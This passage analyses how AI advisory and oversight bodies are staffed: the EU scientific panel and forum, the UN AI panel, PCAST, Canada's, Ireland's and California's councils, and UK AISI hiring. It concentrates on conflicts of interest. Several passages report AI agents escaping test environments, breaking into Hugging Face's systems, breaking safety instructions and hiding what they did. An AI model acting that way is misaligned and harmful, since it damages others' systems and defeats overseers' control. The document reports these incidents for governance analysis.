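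Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the panel would have the weakest means of getting information about unreleased models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to propose topics. The members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, and the panel was still defining its work, which suggests that substantial opinions would take some time. After less than six months, it is too early to tell whether the panel would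 issue an alert that the AI Office did not want.

The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders that autumn, which Uuk summarises, were more concerned about the evidence itself. They included three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check such claims, for instance about computing power and test results. The panel can get a company's documents through an information request, but it needs an evaluation to find out whether they are accurate.

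### The advisory forum

The labs and other companies can seek seats in the advisory forum instead. The Commission appoints the forum's members, and Article 67 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*, requires a balanced selection of industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. It also requires balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between smaller firms and other companies. The list does not include trade unions, so they have to compete for places as part of civil society. The EU's committee on workplace safety, by contrast, gives them a seat for every country.

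The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve two-year terms, which can be renewed once. Five permanent members sit alongside them: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies.

Civil society groups dispute whether the result is balanced. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), itself a member, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or 21%. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it objected that only about a fifth of the seats went to groups focused on rights and the public interest. The figure is a reason for concern but does not prove a breach of Article 67. Academics and public bodies can also count as non-commercial, and an industry association can be registered as a non-profit. An even split would require 87 non-commercial members,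 so at least 51 would have to come from outside the 36. The Commission's description of the forum lists the types of member but not the number of each. Publishing those numbers would largely settle the dispute.

The groups were also angry about the delay. Applications closed in September 2025, and on 29 April 2026 ECNL (2026) and other organisations wrote to the head of the AI Office that they had received too little information despite several requests for a timetable. Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing guidelines under the Act and a package of amendments to it. According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, discussion of the amendments was limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mostly of industry representatives. If so, companies were already being heard, and the balance rule had no effect because the forum did not yet exist.

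The Commission announced the forum about a month after the letter. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the selection also aimed for gender and geographical balance and a "well-calibrated" range of expertise. These aims do not address the complaint about interests, but the forum's later choices partly did. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Nunes Santos, who represents the commercial members, comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, rather than from a frontier developer.

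Equal chairs will help only if the forum can discuss what matters to both sides. The forum gives opinions when the AI Board or the Commission asks for them, while the scientific panel can start an alert on its own. In November the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. A union that wanted an opinion on workplace surveillance would first have to persuade the Commission or the Board to request one.

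## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The EU excludes people who work for AI providers from its scientific panel. On the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, seven of the 40 members work for companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It must give governments one report a year and can add shorter briefs, but it has no power to demand documents.

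### How 2,600 applicants became 40 members

The UN General Assembly set the panel's founding rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

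The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. The General Assembly then made the appointments. This process most resembles ministerial appointment followed by a confirmation vote by governments. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates (UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*).

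In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The Philippine outlet Inquirer reported that she also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. She had a point about the selection, because the published criteria and the number of applicants do not show how the reviewers got from 2,600 names to 40, or how much a government's nomination counted.

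Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate saw a potential conflict of interest in his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39.

### Who the members are

The UN's *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member. The table sorts members by their main post, which takes some judgement because several hold more than one post.

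| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| University or academic research institute | 27 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 |
| Employer not given | 1 |

The seven company members come from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank (the Russian bank), Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. At least three of the academics also founded or are partners in AI businesses. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, now runs a research laboratory, so he counts under public research. The resolution has no cooling-off period.

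The limit of two members per affiliation does little to contain industry influence, because a panel made up of two people from each of 20 companies would satisfy it. Princeton and ETH Zürich have reached the limit, but no company has.

The panel also gets less inside knowledge from its company members than one might expect from their number. None of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft's member runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Google DeepMind's member leads work on AI research and healthcare. Both bring useful experience, but it differs from knowing how the leading labs train and test their strongest models. Meta's member, who directs research on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, probably comes closest to having that knowledge.

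The UN had 65 applicants for every seat, so it could very likely have found seven more people without company jobs. The number of applicants does not show how many were qualified, but the UN would struggle to argue that it had no choice.

### Independence from governments and from companies

A panel like this can lose its independence to the governments that appoint it or to the industry it studies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that countries argued mainly about independence from governments. Developing countries wanted states to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

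Yet the final rules protect the panel better from governments than from companies. Governments can nominate people and vote on the list, but after that they have no formal part in the work. The UN's *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". By contrast, governments approve the main summary of each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The resolution also gives no one the power to dismiss a member, so a government that disliked a report could not purge the panel as Kennedy purged the US vaccine committee. But this would also make it hard to remove a member who had concealed a serious conflict of interest.

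Governments still have influence over the panel because it relies on voluntary contributions. They can also reconsider its terms of reference through a General Assembly review that starts in 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

The resolution relies almost entirely on disclosure to guard against company influence. The only employees it excludes from the panel are the UN's own. It does not specify who reviews the disclosures or what counts as a serious conflict, and it does not require recusal. It requires donations to be made public, but not members' interests. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Meta cannot instruct its research director on what to write for the panel, but he still depends on Meta for his salary.

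Oweke points out that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of governments that sets their procedures, including their conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and apply the rules themselves. This keeps governments out but leaves the members to regulate their own conflicts of interest.

### What the co-chairs told governments

On 19 June 2026 the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. Many of the panel's members had ties to large technology companies, AI developers or national research bodies, so the EU (2026) asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice and how it kept those organisations out of its internal discussions.

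Ressa replied that disclosures were ongoing, that the panel had confidentiality arrangements, and that it strictly limited who could attend meetings or see documents (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing...* (2026)). She said members raised any concerns about undue influence among themselves. These are sensible precautions against leaks and outside pressure, but they are less useful against a member's own conflict of interest. Ressa did not mention any circumstances in which a member would have to withdraw.

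The panel's working methods offer some further protection. Members ranked seven working groups and chose where they could contribute most, but everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. At the end, each member could refuse to endorse the report and have the disagreement recorded, though nobody did. A company scientist therefore could not block a finding that most of the others supported, and a critic was more likely to see a biased draft than on the American chemical limits committee of the 1970s. Ressa acknowledged the drawback that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and she described the result as the minimum level of the panel's concern.

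### The criticism of July 2026

The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers could not judge whether the report was independent. The report included no declarations of individual members' interests. It named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether the help was in cash or in kind.

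Their objection to the evidence is more serious. The panel warned in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on material from developers or people close to them, including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it corrected for this.

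The panel can't avoid such evidence altogether. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and unlike the EU panel, it has no route to company documents, so it depends on what others publish. Replacing all seven company members with professors would not change that. But the panel could record where each important result came from, whether anyone outside the company had repeated it, and whether the developer had chosen which results to release.

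Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received so much more attention than everyday harms and inequality, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question anyone's integrity and said that the missing information was not evidence of capture. A panel might emphasise catastrophic risk because the evidence justifies it. But Ressa had told governments that the panel relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, so neither report is fully independent confirmation of the other.

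The critics also have connections. They disclosed that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the editor of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network. The critics were asking the panel for roughly the same kind of disclosure.

### Judging OpenAI, and the funders' ties

The panel made its first judgement on a particular developer in a brief released on 21 September. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate lesson the panel drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done (UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together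 in 2026* (2026)).

The panel was not eager to please the labs, and its criticism of training methods also applied well beyond OpenAI, including to companies that employ some of its members. Still, the brief shows why recusal rules matter. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested heavily in it, so employees of all three had possible conflicts of interest, which could have biased them in different directions. Oweke notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel issued this one as an advance, unedited version.

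At an event in New York the same day, a reporter asked about former lab employees who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). One of those former employees had left Google DeepMind in July. Both co-chairs also called for a calmer debate, and Barral may well hold her view as a scientist. But it also suits her employer, and listeners had no way to tell her scientific judgment from the company's interest.

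Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties...*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The word "conflicts" in the headline supports little by itself, since it could mean that members had declared such ties and the UN considered them manageable, or that the ties should have kept someone out of the work. It is also unclear which way such money would sway the panel, as with the charitable grants to the EU's experts.

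### Public and confidential declarations

Published declarations would have let readers examine such ties themselves. Tucker and colleagues compare how other international bodies handle these ties, and the EU's AI panel is a further example.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a public database of individual forms |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
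| IPCC | A standing committee reviews individual forms in confidence |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The Commission publishes them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members disclose before and after appointment; the July report included no individual declarations |

The medicines agency's system lets outsiders, such as journalists, compare a member's form with published papers and company records. *Science* tried to do this with US drug advisers, but the FDA failed to find two of the forms. The drawback of the agency's system is that some experts may not want their own or their family's finances published online.

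Confidential review avoids that problem and may make people franker. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so the IPCC's approach depends on a committee with the standing to act on what it reads. As of June, the UN panel had described confidentiality and ongoing disclosure but no such committee, so it had the main disadvantage of the IPCC's system without its main safeguard.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. That seems right for a body of 40 people, since publishing their forms is not much work and the members are already public figures in their field. They also propose pooling donations, so that no government pays for a particular report, and separating the scientific work from the secretariat. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, but it has its own policy aims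 and helped review the candidates. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted to give the office this role.

### The Oxford alternative

Four months before the resolution, Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter separation in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. It would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who earned significant sums from either, but would accept former employees.

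Companies would instead have their own advisory council, with seats for large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. It would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the draft report. Civil society would have a similar council. Each council could add a footnote to the report only if its members agreed unanimously. Up to three experts with industry ties could also join each of four working groups of 15 to 20 members.

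Morse and colleagues accept that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", and expect companies that meet the experts regularly to share more of it. The arrangement would also make it clearer whether people from industry were giving their own opinions or their companies'. A Google executive on the industry council, for example, would be a representative member, speaking for the company.

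The ban would have excluded the present panel's seven company members and probably some of its members from public research bodies. Taken literally, it might also exclude professors at state universities in countries where they are government employees, though that is very unlikely to be the intention.

Its larger weakness is the power it would give governments. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the final report, and could rewrite the text by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to use a report they helped shape, and that a two-thirds rule is faster than seeking consensus, as the IPCC does. But a two-thirds majority could then remove a finding it disliked, which states cannot do to the existing panel's reports.

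The UN did end up with a forum for technology executives, but it does not answer to the scientific panel. According to Common Dreams, the ITU and the UN were convening an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive as co-chair and Amazon's head among its members. Salesforce's chief scientist already sat on the scientific panel, so the company had a place in both.

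## National AI councils chosen by the executive: the United States, Canada and Ireland

Governments voted on the UN panel's members, though only as a complete list. Most national AI councils lack even that check, because a president, prime minister or minister chooses their members. The United States, Canada and Ireland have each filled a council this way, and each has appointed people with money at stake in AI.

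### The US president's science council

President Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes almost all of them as current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Sergey Brin co-founded Google. Jensen Huang's Nvidia and Lisa Su's AMD sell chips to AI developers, and Oracle, which has two seats, rents them computing power. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies. The only university scientist is John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics.

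Nobody on that list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the members' interests are not all the same. A report that blamed OpenAI for poor safeguards might please Meta and worry Nvidia. But a recommendation to limit the size of training runs would hurt nearly all the companies involved.

Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but they chose more academics. Of the 15 people who served on Trump's first council, eight were university scientists, two were chief executives, and five were heads of research or chief technology officers. Under President Biden, 19 of 28 members were academics, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. A head of research can usually explain in detail how a company tests its products, while a chief executive is the person most responsible for the company's value. The new members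 do have technical knowledge, but the three chief executives with doctorates from MIT earned them in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and plasma physics.

The council's legal basis is an executive order of January 2025. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members, including two co-chairs from the White House. The president appoints the outside members, who must have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". No organisation has a right to nominate anyone, and the order contains no rules on terms of office, disclosure or removal.

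The U.S. Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), which covered Trump's first council, filled some of those gaps. Members were special government employees, subject to the ethics rules, and served "at the pleasure of the President". If the present council works the same way, the president can dismiss a member whose conclusions he dislikes. He can also close the council, since Congress did not create it. A court challenge like the one against Kennedy's vaccine committee would probably be harder here, because the law that lets judges review agencies' choices does not cover the president's choices.

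### The report on AI risk

The Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned the council's report in October, consists of cabinet members and other officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen's firm. Because the force has no outside members, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover it. Outsiders sit on the council instead, which makes the council's membership more important.

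The council's members are poorly suited to the report's subjects. One is biosecurity, but the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper had complained in March that the council included "not a single biologist". Another is "model control and accountability", a subject in which Zuckerberg and Brin have a direct stake.

The members may not write much of the report. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. If that practice continues, the report on AI could be more thorough and more independent than the list of members suggests. The history of workplace chemical limits shows how much depends on who writes the first draft. Members could still remove findings they disliked, and readers would notice only if the council also published the staff's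 draft.

It is also unclear what evidence the council would see. Under the 2025 order, agencies must supply information that the co-chairs request, as far as the law permits. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). If the council asked for those warnings, the head of Meta might read about failures at rival companies, but without them the council would lack some of the government's best evidence when writing about the control of AI models. The institute's staff could instead read the warnings and pass on only their findings.

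The US government's own AI testing centre could in principle also supply independent evidence. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The council was due to meet on 6 November to advise the task force, but the administration cancelled the meeting. Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*, reports that the Energy Department's website briefly listed a new date of 13 November, which the department then withdrew. The White House did not answer questions about the reason, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), relaying a Reuters story. The cancellation came days after Democrats won control of Congress and just after technology shares fell sharply, partly on fears that the new Congress would slow AI down,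 but neither event has been established as the reason.

By early December there was no public sign of the report or a new meeting date. The task force's 120 days run out around 12 February 2027, which leaves little time for a serious study of three large subjects. The White House had also promised more members "in the near future". Counting the co-chairs, at most nine seats remain, enough for several biologists and AI researchers. But in late October the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still referred to the March group as "the first members", which suggests no others had been added.

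### What the ethics rules allow

If council members are special government employees, the criminal conflict-of-interest law that binds the FDA's advisers, *18 USC 208* (OpenJurist's copy), also covers them. The official who appoints a member can grant a waiver after reviewing the member's financial disclosure and certifying in writing that the need for the member outweighs the conflict. The FDA has to publish its waivers, but the public generally has to request those issued elsewhere.

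The law also does not cover broad policy. It bars members only from a "particular matter" that affects their own finances and concerns specific people or an identifiable group, such as the companies in one industry. The ethics regulations make a further exception for advisory committee members whose employer would be affected only in the same way as the rest of its industry. Zuckerberg's job at Meta would therefore probably not stop him from discussing rules for all AI developers. But the exception does not cover shares, and he, Brin, Huang and Ellison have some of the largest shareholdings in the world. They would most likely need waivers to work on recommendations aimed at AI developers, unless officials treated the report as broad policy. It is unclear whether the White House has issued any waivers.

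Its earlier waivers for David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, are not encouraging. They covered his previous post as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks sold some of his technology holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks left the adviser post in March 2026, saying he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence in government, argues that he continued to direct AI policy from the council.

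The legal test gives wide discretion to the person who applies it. A president who chose executives because they run large technology companies is unlikely to decide that he doesn't need them.

### Should the people who build AI advise on it?

The administration's case begins with the council's purpose. The 2025 order sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and refers to empowering entrepreneurs. Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that "America leads—and wins" in AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and the other co-chair, said it would also consider what new technology means for American workers.

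The appointments make sense for the first of these purposes. People who decide how many chips to make or data centres to build know what limits that work, which many academics don't. Chief executives can also commit their companies to a safeguard, whereas a research scientist can only recommend one. Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, told Scientific American that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities, and that this one was "about what you would expect".

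Scientists' objections in the spring were mainly about research. *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports widespread concern that the council will put technological interests ahead of scientific ones. It notes that the order promised members from academia, industry and government, but only one of the new members was an academic.

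Critics have a better argument now that the council has been asked to report on AI risk, because the request changed its task without changing its members. Knowing how to build data centres faster helps a council promote the industry, but it is much less useful for deciding who should pay when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Companies that might have to pay should not be the main source of advice on that. The administration could answer that the task force will hear from others before it decides. But the administration has not published a list of them, and only the council's report would have official standing.

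### Two earlier federal panels

Lab employees had advised the US government before. In April 2022 the Commerce Department appointed 27 people to the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had provided for in a 2020 law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business each had an employee on it. The public nominated the candidates, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

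Those four made up 15% of the members. Zuckerberg and Brin make up the same share of the President's Council, so the two bodies differ in their other seats. The 2022 committee had seven university academics, several people from civil society groups and the head of a technology institute at the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. If a lab employee had claimed that a rule was unworkable, other members would have had both the knowledge and a reason to challenge the claim.

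The Department of Homeland Security went further in 2024 by appointing the heads of the labs. Its 22-member board on AI safety and security, which advised on the use of AI in services such as power and transport, included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also had seats. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the board. Two months later the new administration ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department, including this board's.

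### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a 13-member council on 2 October 2026. In *Federal government launches new national AI council*, Nichols (2026) says the Prime Minister's Office formed the council and mentions no open call. No member works for a leading American lab. The technical experts include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins; and Sanja Fidler, who led a laboratory at Nvidia before starting an AI company.

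Several other members invest in technology. Ajay Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs each co-founded an investment firm that backs AI companies, and John Graham runs CPP Investments, which manages Canada's public pension money. These interests matter because the council is to advise on "fostering national champions" and building AI infrastructure under Canadian control, as well as on safety and the protection of democracy. Jacobs's firm, Radical Ventures, was an early investor in Cohere, the Canadian developer that an adviser would naturally suggest as a national champion. Jacobs may know better than anyone else on the council what such a company needs, but he could also profit from the advice.

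Readers can tell from members' jobs that these conflicts exist, but not how large they are. Judging their size would require declarations of each investor's holdings and board seats, and it is unclear whether Canada will publish any.

Other members have ties to the government. Patrick Pichette heads its new Digital Transformation Agency, and Thomas Pitfield, now a senator, was Carney's principal secretary. Valérie Pisano runs Mila, a research institute that depends partly on federal money, and Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, has Canadian government backing. Any of them could suffer for disagreeing with the prime minister, even though his office promised "independent, practical advice".

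BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that, according to his office, Carney will also help set the council's agenda and pay particular attention to areas where departments' responsibilities overlap. His involvement makes it more likely that somebody with power will act on the advice. But a politician can use the agenda to steer a council as effectively as a company can. If Carney never asks whether a subsidised national champion is safe, the council may never address the question.

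None of the council's 13 members is a union official, although the council is also supposed to advise on how all Canadians can prosper from AI. The government's separate advisory group on AI and labour does little to make up for this, because questions about AI at work involve the departments for labour, industry and privacy, and the new council is the body meant to deal with such overlaps. A union confined to the labour group could object to a policy only after the prime minister's council had shaped it.

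### Ireland's open call

Ireland's government filled its AI Advisory Council through a public call for expressions of interest. The council started work in January 2024 with 14 members and an initial term of two years. Business Post's *Open AI, Amazon, and legal execs to sit on state’s new AI* reported at the time that the members included representatives of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. After a second call, the government updated the membership that November.

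The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* gives the later list of 15 members. Six are academics, and most of the others work in business or law. One member, Bernard Harbor, is a former official of the trade union Fórsa. Abeba Birhane, who led the study that counted cases of AI companies' influence in news stories, sat on the same council as OpenAI's employee.

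That employee, Emma Redmond, was OpenAI's head of privacy and data protection for the EU. Amazon's employee, Sasha Rubel, was a head of public policy. Both jobs involve dealing with governments rather than training models. Redmond could usefully tell the council how European privacy law affects an AI company, but so could plenty of lawyers who do not work at a lab. The usual reason for accepting a lab employee's conflict of interest is that nobody else knows how the most capable systems work. That reason does not apply to a company's lawyers and policy staff, so a government that wants a lab's technical knowledge should ask for an engineer.

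The Irish council answers the government's requests but also draws up its own programme of work on subjects it considers a priority, a freedom Canada's council may lack. If Birhane thought the government was neglecting corporate influence, she could try to persuade her colleagues to examine it without waiting for a minister to ask. The council is also supposed to explain AI to the public and promote trustworthy uses of it, including through media interviews. This is awkward for a member whose employer sells AI, because the audience may mistake the company's view for the state's.

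### California's vetoed board

California's legislature tried to limit the executive's choice by law. Its 2024 bill on frontier models, SB 1047, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with power to approve or block regulations, including changes to which models the law covered. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate: one each from the AI industry and the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the state assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the senate's rules committee would have chosen the other two.

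| Body | Nominator | Appointer | Members from AI developers | Disclosure | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US President's Council, 2026 | No set procedure | President | Meta's chief executive, a Google co-founder | Not in the order; required if members are special government employees | Not in the order; at the president's pleasure under the 2019 charter |
| US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | The public | Commerce Department | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear | Unclear |
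| US Homeland Security board, 2024 | No set procedure | Homeland security secretary | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others | Unclear | Department ended all memberships in 2025 |
| Canada's council, 2026 | No open call reported | Prime minister | None from the leading American labs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ireland's council, 2024 | Open call | Government | OpenAI, Amazon | Unclear | Unclear |
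| California's board, proposed 2024 | No set procedure | Governor, assembly speaker and senate committee | One seat for the AI industry | Never took office | Never took office |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection, which had little to do with the board, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. The frontier model law he signed a year later has no such board.

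The governor would still have chosen a majority of the board, so the split would not have made it independent of the governor. Labels such as "expert in AI safety" also leave room for a compliant choice, since a safety researcher may work for a lab or hold shares in one. But no single official could have filled the board with executives, and the legislature's four appointees could have objected publicly if the governor's five were too lenient. The reserved seats would also have ensured a minimum range of knowledge. Under a similar rule, Trump would have had to appoint someone who understood biological weapons before anyone could ask his council to report on biosecurity.

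## Using lab knowledge without giving labs a vote

A government can learn what lab employees know without appointing them to a panel. It can hire them as public staff, question them while independent experts write the report, or ask them to comment on a draft they don't control. Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report each use at least one of these methods. None of them gives a lab a vote, but they differ in who writes the first draft, who can withhold information and what happens when a lab refuses to take part.

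### Hiring from the labs

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce. In its first progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, or AI companies might end up "marking their own homework". Within 11 weeks the taskforce had researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft.

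By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had previously led OpenAI's governance team. In September she announced that she would leave her full-time job as chief technology officer and become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

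The AI Security Institute pays technical staff a civil service salary plus an allowance. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which seeks people to attack models' safeguards, gives the rates for autumn 2026.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
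| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The employer also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 at the top level. Even so, £145,000 is only about a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas estimates a high-quality AI engineer earns. The institute instead offers early access to unreleased models, ample computing power and freedom from product deadlines.

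Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, so an engineer arriving from San Francisco might have to wait before doing the most sensitive work. The institute also uses secondments and consulting contracts. Conflict rules should treat an engineer on loan from a lab as a lab employee, because the lab would still employ them.

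The institute's own staff write its tests and findings, which keeps companies from drafting the assessments of their own products, as company consultants did with American chemical limits. The institute's access to models is less secure, because labs allow testing before release voluntarily and the British government's memorandum with Anthropic is not binding.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, a first for the company according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official gave as one reason that "they're American companies". The two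 labs had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, the institute had no legal way to insist on access. A lab that disliked the institute's findings could also withhold its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

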